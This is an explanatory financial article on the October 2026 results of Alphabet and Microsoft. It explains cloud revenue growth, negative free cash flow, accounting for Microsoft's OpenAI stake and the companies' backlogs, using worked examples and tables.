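# Alphabet's and Microsoft's October 2026 results: doubled cloud revenue, negative free cash flow and $10 billion from OpenAI

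## How company accounts record AI spending, sales and stakes

On 28 October 2026 Alphabet, the parent company of Google, and Microsoft reported their results for July to September. Revenue at Alphabet's Google Cloud division, which rents out computing power, rose 103% from a year earlier to $30.7 billion. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets, which was $9.1 billion more than the cash from its operations, according to Gerut (2026) in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. Microsoft's sales to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, came to $10 billion, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue, according to Bishop (2026) in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. Microsoft also owns part of OpenAI, and the quarter's gain on that stake, which is separate from the sales, added $207 million to net income, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings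 release.

### What a cloud business sells

A cloud business owns data centres and sells the use of their computers over the internet. Customers pay for processors by the hour, storage by volume, or finished software by subscription, and the supplier takes care of the buildings, electricity and repairs. Microsoft's main cloud service is Azure, and Google's is Google Cloud Platform. Some customers want computing power on AI chips to run their own models, and others want ready-made AI tools. Alphabet credited both kinds of demand for its cloud growth in the June 2026 quarter, in a release reproduced in StorageNewsletter's *Alphabet: Fiscal 2Q26 Financial Results* (2026).

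AI labs, the companies whose main business is building large AI models, use a lot of raw computing power. Training a large model ties up tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and answering users' questions afterwards takes more chips around the clock. To own the chips and data centres, a lab would need land, a large power connection and tens of billions of dollars before it earned anything, and would then wait years for the buildings. Renting gets it the chips sooner and lets it pay as it uses them, but it also pays the supplier's profit margin and often signs a long contract. The cloud company bears the up-front cost instead and records it in its own accounts.

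### From a sale to cash

Revenue is the value of what a company delivered to customers in a period, whether or not they have paid. The unpaid part can be large. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June 2026. Operating income is revenue minus the costs of running the business. Net income is what remains for shareholders after interest, tax, and gains or losses on investments.

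Companies calculate net income by subtracting expenses and tax from revenue in steps. For example, Microsoft (2025) reported revenue of $77.7 billion for the quarter that ended in September 2025. Subtracting $24.0 billion for the direct cost of what it sold and $15.7 billion for research, marketing and administration left operating income of $38.0 billion. Subtracting another $3.7 billion of net other expense and $6.6 billion of tax left net income of $27.7 billion.

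Spending on servers and data centres reduces profit gradually. Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on assets that last for years, and accounting rules require a company to spread that cost over each asset's expected life. The yearly charge is called depreciation. When capex grows quickly, depreciation lags far behind it. Alphabet's depreciation in the September 2026 quarter was $8.4 billion, about a sixth of its capex, according to figures Rijo (2026) compiled in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. The rest will reduce profit later. Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer, told analysts earlier in 2026 that the investment would keep weighing on profits through depreciation and energy costs, Durán reported in *Alphabet shares surge as Google Cloud delivers record revenue growth*.

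Operating cash flow is the cash a company's operations generate, before capex. Accountants calculate it by starting with net income, adding back non-cash charges (mainly depreciation), subtracting non-cash gains, and adjusting for bills that customers or the company have yet to pay. In Microsoft's 2025 quarter, these adjustments turned net income of $27.7 billion into operating cash flow of $45.1 billion. Depreciation and similar charges added $13.1 billion and a fall in what customers owed added $16.5 billion, while other items reduced the total. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex. Microsoft spent $19.4 billion on property and equipment, so its free cash flow was $25.7 billion.

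Companies also report backlog, the value of signed sales that they have yet to deliver and record as revenue. Microsoft calls its backlog commercial remaining performance obligation, and it stood at $677 billion at the end of September 2026. Backlog is not revenue or cash, and its value depends on customers' ability to pay when payment is due. For the buyer, the same contract is a purchase commitment, an agreement to buy later that mostly does not yet count as debt. OpenAI, for example, has agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). Cloud companies make purchase commitments too, and Alphabet's come to $1.08 trillion, according to Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026).

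A run rate is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, spoke in October of a "half-trillion dollar revenue run rate", which is the quarter's revenue of $127.6 billion multiplied by four. The run rate is close to the year's revenue for a steady business but higher for a fast-growing one. A start-up with quarterly sales of $1 million, $2 million, $3 million and $4 million has sold $10 million in the year but can truthfully announce a run rate of $16 million.

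### A profitable firm that runs out of cash

Suppose a firm pays $10 billion for servers on the first day of a year. It expects them to last five years and to be worth nothing afterwards, so depreciation is $2 billion a year. Customers pay $4 billion a year in rent. Power, staff and repairs cost $1 billion. The servers therefore bring in $3 billion of cash a year, and after depreciation the firm reports operating income of $1 billion. (Tax and interest are left out, and every customer pays on time.)

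If the firm never buys another server, free cash flow is minus $7 billion in the first year and plus $3 billion in each of the next four. The five-year total is $5 billion, the same as the profit, so profit and cash differ only in timing.

Now let demand grow so fast that the firm doubles its purchases every year, always on the same terms.

| Year | Capex ($bn) | Revenue | Depreciation | Operating income | Operating cash flow | Free cash flow |
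|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −7 |
| 2 | 20 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 9 | −11 |
| 3 | 40 | 28 | 14 | 7 | 21 | −19 |
| 4 | 80 | 60 | 30 | 15 | 45 | −35 |
| 5 | 160 | 124 | 62 | 31 | 93 | −67 |
| Total | 310 | 228 | 114 | 57 | 171 | −139 |

Every batch of servers makes money, and operating income more than doubles each year. Over five years the firm earns $57 billion, but it spends $139 billion more than it takes in. It has to cover the difference by drawing on savings, borrowing or selling new shares. If lenders and shareholders refuse to provide money in year five, it cannot pay for that year's servers, even if customers are waiting for them.

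If the firm stopped buying servers after year five, those it already owns would bring in $294 billion over the following four years. That would leave it $155 billion ahead, which is exactly its total profit over the whole nine years. So negative free cash flow is not in itself a sign of a bad business. But this result depends on the firm's guesses about how much rent the servers will earn and how long they will last, which it makes before it has received most of the money.

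The profit depends on both how long the chips last and how much rent they earn. If newer chips make a $10 billion batch worthless after three years, the batch will have brought in only $9 billion. The firm will have reported $1 billion of profit in each of those years, but will then have to write off the $4 billion not yet depreciated, for an overall loss of $1 billion. Assuming too long a life overstates early profits but doesn't change the cash the firm receives. If the rent falls from $4 billion to $3 billion a year, the annual profit disappears. A cloud company that rents to a few large customers who are themselves losing money has reason to worry about falling rent.

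### Owning a quarter of the customer

The accounts get harder to read when the supplier also owns part of its customer. Suppose the firm pays an AI lab $5 billion for new shares and ends up owning a quarter of it. The lab then has net assets (what it owns minus what it owes) of $20 billion. During the year, the lab rents $4 billion of computing power from the firm and loses $8 billion. At the end of the year, it sells more new shares to outside investors, who pay $18 billion for a fifth of the enlarged company.

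The firm records the $4 billion of rent as revenue, just as it would from an unrelated customer, but receives the cash only when the lab pays. If the lab has paid $3 billion by the end of the year, the firm lists the other $1 billion as money owed to it.

The firm accounts for the lab's loss using the equity method, under which a large minority owner records its share of the other company's profit or loss. The firm's quarter of the $8 billion loss is $2 billion. It reports this below operating income and lowers the stake's carrying value from $5 billion to $3 billion, without paying any cash. The lab's costs include its $4 billion rent to the firm. Without that rent, the lab's loss would have been $4 billion smaller and the firm's share of it $1 billion smaller. The sale therefore adds $4 billion to the firm's revenue but takes $1 billion back out of its net income.

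The lab, whose net assets have fallen to $12 billion, then sells new shares for $18 billion, which raises its net assets to $30 billion. The firm's holding shrinks from 25% to 20%, but its share of the lab's net assets rises from $3 billion, the value at which it carried the stake, to $6 billion. The firm records the extra $3 billion as a dilution gain. This is a paper gain, since the $18 billion goes to the lab, and it arises because the new investors paid more per share than the firm's book value per share. If they had paid less, the firm would have recorded a loss.

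| Event | Where the firm records it | Amount ($bn) | Firm's cash that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm buys the stake | Investment on the balance sheet | 5 | −5 |
| Lab rents servers | Revenue | 4 | +3, with 1 still owed |
| Lab makes a loss | Equity-method loss, below operating income | −2 | 0 |
| Lab sells new shares to outsiders | Dilution gain, below operating income | +3 | 0 |

The firm's free cash flow includes the $3 billion of rent it received from the lab but excludes the $5 billion it paid for its stake, because buying shares in another company is not capex. An investor who looked only at free cash flow would see a customer bringing in money, although the firm has so far paid the lab $2 billion more than it has got back. The dilution gain is also a poor guide, because it brings in no cash even though the share sale behind it gives the lab $18 billion from which to pay next year's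 rent.

Microsoft's figures follow this division. In its 2025 release, the company reported results with and without the effect of its OpenAI stake. Revenue and operating income were the same in both, but net income was $27.7 billion with the stake's losses and $30.8 billion without them.

### Stakes at market value

US accounting rules generally presume that an owner with 20% to 50% of a company's votes has enough influence to use the equity method. Companies usually carry smaller stakes in listed businesses at current market value and include each rise or fall in net income. They may keep smaller stakes in private businesses at cost until a sale of similar shares reveals a new price, so gains arrive in jumps.

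The choice of method can greatly change reported profit. Outside investors paid $18 billion for a fifth of the invented lab, so the firm's own fifth is also worth $18 billion at market value. Recording the stake at that value would give the firm a gain of $13 billion on its $5 billion purchase. The equity method gives a net gain of $1 billion, although the shares and cash are the same in both cases. The lab's $8 billion loss affects the market-value figure only if it changes what buyers will pay.

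Market prices pulled down Alphabet's net income in the September 2026 quarter. Operating income rose 30%, but net income fell 24% because Alphabet lost $8.66 billion on its shareholdings, after gaining $10.73 billion on them a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The analyst Luke Lango, quoted by Gerut, traced the loss to Alphabet's stake in the rocket company SpaceX and called it "accounting noise". That is a fair description as far as cash and the cloud business are concerned, but a lower share price still reduces what Alphabet could raise by selling the stake.

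### Calendars and documents

Alphabet's financial year is the calendar year. Microsoft's runs from July to June and is numbered by the year in which it ends, so the two companies label the same quarter differently.

| Three months ending | Alphabet | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Third quarter of 2025 | First quarter of fiscal 2026 |
| December 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of fiscal 2026 |
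| March 2026 | First quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of fiscal 2026 |
| June 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | Fourth quarter of fiscal 2026 |
| September 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | First quarter of fiscal 2027 |

Microsoft's $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in fiscal 2026 covers July 2025 to June 2026, so it excludes the $10 billion from the September 2026 quarter.

Companies first publish their results in a press release. US companies send it to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, as an attachment to a short form called an 8-K, as Alphabet (2025) did with its October 2025 results. The company chooses what to put at the top and may add "non-GAAP" figures, which depart from the standard US accounting rules (GAAP) in ways the company must explain. Microsoft's adjusted profit leaves out its OpenAI stake but not all its stakes in AI labs. The adjusted earnings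 of $4.81 a share that it highlighted for the June 2026 quarter included a $3.2 billion gain on its holding in Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, according to figures in Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026).

The quarterly filing, Form 10-Q, is longer and has a set structure, with notes that break down some of the totals. Bishop took the $10 billion figure from Microsoft's 10-Q. An outside auditor reviews the quarterly statements but does not audit them, and a review involves fewer checks against contracts, invoices and bank records than an audit does. The annual filing, Form 10-K, contains audited financial statements, but the audit does not cover management's commentary. Microsoft's first audited accounts to include the September 2026 quarter are due in the summer of 2027.

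On the earnings call, usually held the day results are released, executives describe the quarter and take analysts' questions. They often give capex forecasts and comment on demand in ways that don't correspond to any line in the accounts. On Alphabet's October call, Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, spoke of extraordinary demand from AI labs, financial firms and other businesses, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026). Nobody audits such remarks, and companies open their calls with a warning about them. Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* warned that "actual results could differ materially" from what executives expected and referred listeners to the 10-K and 10-Q for the risks.

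## Microsoft as OpenAI's shareholder and supplier, 2019 to August 2026

In 2019, Microsoft announced its first investment in OpenAI, of $1 billion, and became the company's exclusive cloud supplier. Since then, Microsoft has paid for a stake in OpenAI, and OpenAI has paid to use Microsoft's servers.

Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion into OpenAI by the end of June 2026, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026). The commonly quoted figure of $13 billion or more is the amount it has promised. Microsoft first disclosed its percentage stake, and how much of its commitment it had paid, in October 2025, as the newsletter Deep Quarry pointed out. Its annual report for the year to June 2025 had included its losses on OpenAI in a $4.7 billion line labelled "other, net", with no breakdown, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's OpenAI losses hidden as part of $4.7 billion 'other' expense*. A year later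 Microsoft put its pre-tax loss on OpenAI for that year at $4.8 billion, so OpenAI accounted for practically the whole line.

OpenAI also pays Microsoft a share of its revenue. Press reports have put the rate at about 20%, but the companies did not give the percentage in their announcements. Until April 2026, Microsoft also paid OpenAI a share of the revenue from OpenAI products it resold through its cloud.

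### Three contracts in fifteen months

In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity. It kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it new orders before turning to a rival. It also let OpenAI build its own capacity, mainly for research and training. Microsoft (2025) announced that the other main terms would run to 2030. Under those terms, Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology in its own products, such as the Copilot assistant, and OpenAI's API, which connects other companies' software to its models, ran only on Azure.

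In October 2025 OpenAI turned its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. Microsoft held about 27% after the restructuring, a stake it valued at about $135 billion (Microsoft, 2025). That percentage counts employees' shares and assumes that all convertible holdings become ordinary shares. Excluding the effect of OpenAI's then-recent funding rounds, Microsoft's share was 32.5%.

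Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and in exchange OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Jason Ader, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair, wrote that Azure would now have to compete for more of OpenAI's work, according to Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025). Analysts at BNP Paribas were more positive and thought the deal had removed a long-standing worry for investors.

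Some of the terms depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed test but roughly means AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Azure's exclusive rights to the API and the revenue-share agreement, a large source of income for Microsoft, would both last until an independent panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI. On the next day's earnings call, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave 2030 as the alternative end date (Microsoft, 2025).

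The API clause soon became awkward because OpenAI could rent servers from Microsoft's rivals but, with few exceptions, could not sell API access to its models through them. In early 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business (THE Journal, *Microsoft and OpenAI Announce Revised Alliance, Loosening Exclusive Ties*, 2026). OpenAI also had a deal with Google Cloud (Foley, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, 2026).

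On 27 April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced an amendment that let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs to 2032, but OpenAI may now grant the same rights to others. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, regardless of its technological progress, up to a total cap. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) presented as what Microsoft got in return for giving up exclusivity.

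| Term | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New capacity for OpenAI | Microsoft has first refusal | No first refusal; OpenAI to buy $250bn more from Azure | Microsoft remains "primary cloud partner" |
| OpenAI's API | Azure only | Azure only until AGI, except for US national security customers | Any cloud; new products normally ship first on Azure |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | To 2030 | To 2032, exclusive until AGI | To 2032, non-exclusive |
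| Revenue share paid by OpenAI | To 2030 | Until a panel confirms AGI | To 2030, with a total cap |
| Revenue share paid by Microsoft | Yes | Yes | None |

The companies did not disclose the percentage or the size of the cap in the April agreement, so outsiders cannot easily judge which of them got the better deal. Microsoft no longer risks losing the payments if AGI is declared. But the cap limits how much Microsoft can gain from OpenAI's growth, and the payments could stop well before 2030 if OpenAI's sales rise fast enough.

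### How the stake moved Microsoft's profit

Microsoft's result as a part-owner, which is separate from its sales to OpenAI, swung widely in the year to June 2026.

| Quarter ending | Effect of the OpenAI stake on Microsoft's net income | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | −$3.1 billion | Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses |
| December 2025 | +$7.6 billion | Dilution gain from the restructuring |
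| March 2026 | −$14 million | Change in OpenAI's net assets |
| June 2026 | +$480 million | Change in OpenAI's net assets |
| Full year | +$5.0 billion | Mostly the dilution gain |

The loss for the September 2025 quarter was about six times the $523 million that Microsoft had recorded a year earlier. The restructuring did not contribute to it, because the companies signed the new agreement four weeks after the quarter ended.

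The gain in the next quarter was mainly a dilution gain from the restructuring, which reduced Microsoft's percentage of OpenAI. Before tax it was $10.0 billion, according to Microsoft's *Form 10-Q* (2026). Earnings per share rose 60% from a year earlier to $5.16, but without the OpenAI stake they rose 24% to $4.14. The gain brought in no cash, and Microsoft subtracted $9.9 billion of gains on investments and derivatives when calculating its operating cash flow.

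Even after this gain, Microsoft's accounts included only a small part of the $135 billion at which it valued the stake. Nadella told analysts that Microsoft had "roughly 10Xed" its investment, and $135 billion is more than eleven times the $11.6 billion it had paid by then. Yet at the end of December 2025 Microsoft carried all its equity-method holdings, including OpenAI, at $11.5 billion. More than $120 billion of the claimed value has therefore never appeared in its profits, and would only if Microsoft sold shares or changed its accounting method.

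The restructuring also changed how Microsoft measures its quarterly result from its stake in OpenAI, as chief financial officer Amy Hood explained in January 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft used to record its share of OpenAI's profit or loss, but it now records its share of the change in OpenAI's net assets. It calculates how much it would receive if OpenAI closed and distributed its net assets at the values in its books, then compares that amount with the previous quarter's. Microsoft uses this method, called hypothetical liquidation at book value, because its rights in a liquidation differ from its percentage of the shares.

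OpenAI's losses reduce its net assets, and new money from investors raises them. If OpenAI lost $10 billion and raised $10 billion in the same quarter, its net assets would not change, and Microsoft might record almost no gain or loss. So the $14 million loss that Microsoft (2026) reported for the March quarter does not mean that OpenAI was close to breaking even.

OpenAI's fundraising probably also contributed to the June gain. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI at the end of March, according to a post on bubbles.town, and about 25% at the end of June. It attributed the year's fall in its percentage to the restructuring and "other funding activity". The $480 million gain that Microsoft (2026) reported added 7 cents to earnings of $4.81 a share.

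### Working backwards to OpenAI's loss

OpenAI does not publish quarterly accounts, so journalists and analysts estimated its loss from Microsoft's September 2025 figures. The most widely circulated estimate was $11.5 billion, which Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* credited to the technology news site The Register. The Deep Dive's *Microsoft Filing Implies $11.5B Loss For OpenAI* calculated it by dividing Microsoft's $3.1 billion share of the loss by its 27% stake in OpenAI.

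Both inputs are doubtful. The $3.1 billion is Microsoft's charge after subtracting the tax it expects to save because of the investment loss, and that saving has no bearing on how much OpenAI lost. The pre-tax charge of $4.1 billion is the better starting point. The 27% is Microsoft's stake after a restructuring that took place after the quarter ended. Firoz Valliji, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, used $4.1 billion and the earlier 32.5% stake to estimate a loss of more than $12 billion, according to Deep News' *Microsoft's Financial Report Suggests OpenAI May Have Incurred $12 Billion Loss*.

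| Microsoft's charge | Divided by 27% | Divided by 32.5% |
|---|---|---|
| $3.1 billion (after tax) | $11.5 billion | $9.5 billion |
| $4.1 billion (before tax) | $15.2 billion | $12.6 billion |

Valliji's version is the most defensible of the four, but it assumes that Microsoft bore losses in proportion to its stake. Both percentages describe what Microsoft would own after a conversion into ordinary shares, and the contract in force before the restructuring may have divided losses differently. If Microsoft had borne 45% of them, for example, a $4.1 billion charge would imply that OpenAI lost $9.1 billion.

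An analyst on the October 2025 call suspected that something other than OpenAI's losses had increased the charge, because it was so much larger than in earlier quarters. Hood replied that all of the increase came from Microsoft's percentage of OpenAI's losses, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Lost $12 Billion in the Previous Quarter*. Her answer supports the general method but does not specify the percentage. Microsoft's disclosures are consistent with an OpenAI loss of roughly $9 billion to $15 billion, but they do not support a figure as exact as $11.5 billion.

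The Deep Dive also took the result as a sign of how fast OpenAI was using up cash, but a company's loss can differ widely from the cash it uses. Since the method changed in October 2025, outsiders also need to know how much new money OpenAI raised to make even the rough calculation from Microsoft's results.

### OpenAI's part of the backlog

Microsoft's backlog stood at $392 billion at the end of September 2025, not counting the new $250 billion order. Three months later it was $625 billion, 110% more than a year earlier. Hood said that about 45% of it came from OpenAI, which works out to about $281 billion.

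The other 55% of the backlog had grown 28% over the year. These percentages imply that OpenAI's part was about $30 billion at the end of 2024 and that OpenAI accounted for roughly three-quarters of the increase during 2025. The rest of the increase came from Anthropic, which had also signed a large Azure contract, and Microsoft's ordinary business customers.

Asked about the risk of relying so heavily on OpenAI, Hood pointed to the remaining $350 billion or so of Microsoft's backlog, which she called larger and more diversified than most competitors' entire backlogs, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q2 Earnings*. This is a reasonable defence of Microsoft's other business, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI will be able to pay for $281 billion of computing power.

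Microsoft's backlog hardly changed in the March 2026 quarter, ending at $627 billion, then rose to $678 billion by the end of June. So the April amendment, which allowed OpenAI to sell through Microsoft's rivals, did not visibly shrink it. Microsoft expected to record about 30% of the June total as revenue within twelve months.

These totals involve some judgement. Microsoft reports its backlog after subtracting reserves, and lists the "potential renegotiation of commitments" among the factors it must consider when estimating the backlog. Any customer might renegotiate, but probably few have done so on the scale of OpenAI, which changed the main terms of its partnership with Microsoft three times between January 2025 and April 2026.

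### The first figure for sales

Until July 2026, investors could see how OpenAI's losses affected Microsoft's profit, but not how much OpenAI bought from Microsoft. Microsoft then disclosed in its annual filing that it had recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June, including revenue-share payments, and that OpenAI still owed it $6.0 billion. This was the first such disclosure, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft po raz pierwszy wyjawił, ile zarobił na współpracy z OpenAI*.

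Microsoft said it disclosed the figure because of an accounting rule. It uses the equity method for its stake in OpenAI, which makes OpenAI a related party, a company with close enough ties that the two might not deal with each other as strangers would. US rules call for disclosure of business with related parties. Microsoft had also used the equity method for OpenAI in earlier years but had not published a sales figure, and it did not provide one for the year to June 2025 alongside the new figure. Without that earlier figure, outsiders cannot work out how much of Azure's 41% growth in the year came from OpenAI.

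The $24.1 billion was about 7% of Microsoft's $331.8 billion in revenue, below the 10% at which Microsoft reports that it depends on a single customer. OpenAI still owed $6.0 billion, a quarter of the year's sales to it. That is three months' worth if OpenAI bought the same amount every month, and less if its purchases were rising. A debt of this size could reflect ordinary payment terms for a fast-growing customer, but Microsoft would have to pursue payment if OpenAI ran short of money.

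Most of the money OpenAI spent with Microsoft in the financial year to June 2026 must have come from OpenAI's own customers and from other investors. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI that year was about twice everything it had invested in the company since 2019. Its total investment rose by only about $0.3 billion in nine months, from $11.6 billion at the end of September 2025 to $11.9 billion at the end of June 2026. Critics of such partnerships worry that the supplier funds its own sales by investing money that the customer then spends on its services, but here the risk for Microsoft is that the other investors stop funding OpenAI.

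### Did OpenAI supply 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue?

OpenAI looks much larger when measured against Microsoft's AI business alone. In August, Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reported an estimate that OpenAI supplied around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue. The estimate divides the $24.1 billion by the $37 billion run rate that Microsoft had announced for its AI business in April, which gives 65%.

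The comparison is between twelve months of recorded sales and a run rate. The AI business was growing by 123% a year, so its actual revenue over those twelve months must have differed from the run rate.

The mismatch of periods is a flaw, but a rough correction does not lower the estimate. If the $37 billion run rate describes the March 2026 quarter and the business grew at a steady percentage throughout, the run rate would have been about $25 billion in the September 2025 quarter, $30 billion in the December quarter and $45 billion in the June 2026 quarter. Adding a quarter of each of the four run rates gives about $34 billion of AI revenue for the year, and OpenAI's $24.1 billion is 70% of that. If the $37 billion describes the month of March alone, the year's total falls to about $32 billion and OpenAI's share rises to about 75%.

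A bigger uncertainty is what Microsoft counts as its AI business, which it has not defined in enough detail to check. If OpenAI supplied $24 billion of the $34 billion, about $10 billion would remain for all other AI products and customers. These include Microsoft 365 Copilot, which grew from 15 million paid seats in January 2026 to more than 30 million in July, the GitHub Copilot coding tool, and all other companies' use of AI on Azure. For all of these, $10 billion seems a little low. One possible explanation is that some of OpenAI's purchases, such as ordinary storage, fall outside the AI business, in which case OpenAI's true share is below 70%.

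The word "entirely" in Corden's title should also be read with care, because the 70% covers OpenAI only as a customer. Microsoft also depends on OpenAI as a supplier, since Copilot and many Azure customers use its models, though that dependence has begun to lessen. By January 2026, more than 1,500 customers had used both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through Foundry, Microsoft's service for building AI applications. Microsoft can offer such customers another lab's model if OpenAI falters, but it would find it much harder to replace the $24 billion a year that OpenAI spends as a customer.

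## Alphabet's cloud growth and cash before October, from late 2025 to July 2026

Alphabet depends less than Microsoft on another company's AI. It develops its own models, called Gemini, and designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Google Cloud rents out TPUs and Nvidia processors, and also sells Workspace, a package of office software.

In the September 2025 quarter, Google Cloud's revenue rose 34% from a year earlier to $15.2 billion and its backlog reached $155 billion, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025). Alphabet as a whole spent $24.0 billion on capex and had $24.5 billion of free cash flow. Nine months later, cloud revenue was growing 82% a year and free cash flow was negative.

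### From plus $24.5 billion to minus $5.9 billion

| Quarter ending ($bn) | Cloud revenue | Growth over a year | Cloud operating margin | Cloud backlog | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 15.2 | 34% | 23.7% | 155 | 48.4 | 24.0 | 24.5 |
| December 2025 | 17.7 | 48% | 30.1% | 240 | 52.4 | 27.9 | 24.6 |
| March 2026 | 20.0 | 63% | 32.9% | 462 | 45.8 | 35.7 | 10.1 |
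| June 2026 (free cash flow turns negative) | 24.8 | 82% | 35.6% | 514 | 39.1 | 44.9 | −5.9 |

The last three columns cover all of Alphabet, which earns most of its profit from Search, YouTube and its other consumer services. The June figures come from AllMind's transcript of the earnings call. The first operating cash flow figure is the sum of the capex and free cash flow in Constellation Research's *Google Cloud Q3 revenue surges 34% as backlog hits $155 billion*.

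Free cash flow fell by about $30 billion between the first and last of these quarters, with about $21 billion of the fall due to higher capex and about $9 billion to lower operating cash flow. But changes to the timing of US tax deductions had increased cash flow in the September 2025 quarter, so the June 2025 quarter is a fairer starting point. Alphabet's twelve-month totals imply that operating cash flow was about $28 billion in that quarter and capex about $22 billion. By the June 2026 quarter, operating cash flow had risen by about $11 billion and capex had doubled, so higher capex explains the whole decline in free cash flow over that year.

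In the quarter when its free cash flow turned negative, Alphabet reported a profit of $112.11 billion, or $9.11 a share, according to Fortune (2026). Most of this came from $98 billion of gains on investments, mainly paper gains on shares it still held.

Google Cloud's operating income also rose quickly, from $3.6 billion in the September 2025 quarter to $8.8 billion in the June 2026 quarter. In the March quarter, ready-made AI products built on models such as Gemini 3 contributed most to Google Cloud's growth, ahead of rented AI chips and ordinary cloud services, according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026).

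Google Cloud's 82% growth in the June quarter includes revenue from two sources it did not have a year earlier. Alphabet completed its purchase of Wiz, a cybersecurity company, in March and has since counted Wiz's sales in Google Cloud. It also delivered TPU systems to customers' own data centres for the first time in the June quarter. Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, said growth had accelerated meaningfully even without those deliveries. When an analyst asked how large the TPU business was, she described the quarter's revenue as a small part of the agreements signed but gave no dollar figure.

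### Anthropic's TPUs and the backlog

On 29 October 2025 Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts that Anthropic planned to use up to one million TPUs. That number is a maximum, so it is unclear how many chips Anthropic must pay for, and Pichai did not put a value on the plan. The quarter had ended four weeks earlier, so the $155 billion backlog may not include the plan.

The backlog then grew by $85 billion in the December quarter, $222 billion in the March quarter and $52 billion in the June quarter. Ashkenazi attributed the December increase to demand from "multiple customers", led by AI products for businesses. She gave a similar reason for the March increase but added that the backlog now included sales of TPU hardware. She did not name Anthropic or any other customer in either explanation.

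An AI lab can rent TPUs or buy them, with different effects on Alphabet's cash. If the lab rents TPUs in a Google data centre, Google pays for the chips and the building as capex, then records revenue as the lab uses the chips. If the lab buys TPU systems for its own data centre, Google builds them as inventory rather than capex, which reduces operating cash flow, and generally records the revenue when it delivers them.

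Hardware sales therefore reduce Alphabet's cash flow at first, but Alphabet doesn't have to pay to house and power the chips. Pichai said in April that the buyers included financial-trading firms and, in some cases, leading AI labs. Alphabet expects to record the vast majority of the revenue from existing hardware agreements in 2027, and has warned that hardware revenue will vary each quarter with shipments.

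In July Ashkenazi said that cloud service contracts made up the "vast majority" of the $514 billion backlog. If that means at least 80%, hardware orders were at most about $103 billion, and more than half of the March quarter's increase came from service contracts. But this does not show how much of the backlog depends on AI labs, because labs that rent chips also sign service contracts. Ashkenazi also spoke of "a broad mix of customers", but a few of them could account for most of the value.

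In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) named many smaller users of Alphabet's AI infrastructure, including the AI lab Ineffable Intelligence, the Korean internet company Kakao, the stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse and the drug makers Pfizer and Roche. He also said existing cloud customers were exceeding their commitments by more than 50%. That is good evidence of demand beyond what customers had promised to buy, though it doesn't show how much of the extra use came from AI labs.

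Alphabet expected to record just over half of the June backlog as revenue within 24 months. That is at least $257 billion, or an average of $32 billion a quarter, about 30% more than Google Cloud's total revenue in the June quarter. New contracts and sales outside the backlog would add to that. Alphabet needs many more data centres and chips to deliver all this.

### Three forecasts for 2026

In October 2025, Alphabet raised its 2025 capex forecast from $85 billion to between $91 billion and $93 billion, and said it expected a "significant increase" in 2026. It spent $91.4 billion in 2025. It then gave three capex forecasts for 2026.

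| Date | Forecast for 2026 capex | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $175–185 billion | Developing AI models, improving Search and advertising, and meeting cloud demand |
| April 2026 | $180–190 billion | Purchase of Intersect |
| July 2026 | $195–205 billion | Faster delivery of computing capacity |

The February forecast was about twice the 2025 total, and SiliconANGLE (2026) called it the most concerning number in the results. Alphabet raised the forecast in April to include investment related to Intersect, a developer of energy and data-centre projects that it had bought in March, not because its existing plans had become more expensive. Ashkenazi also said for the first time that capex would increase significantly again in 2027.

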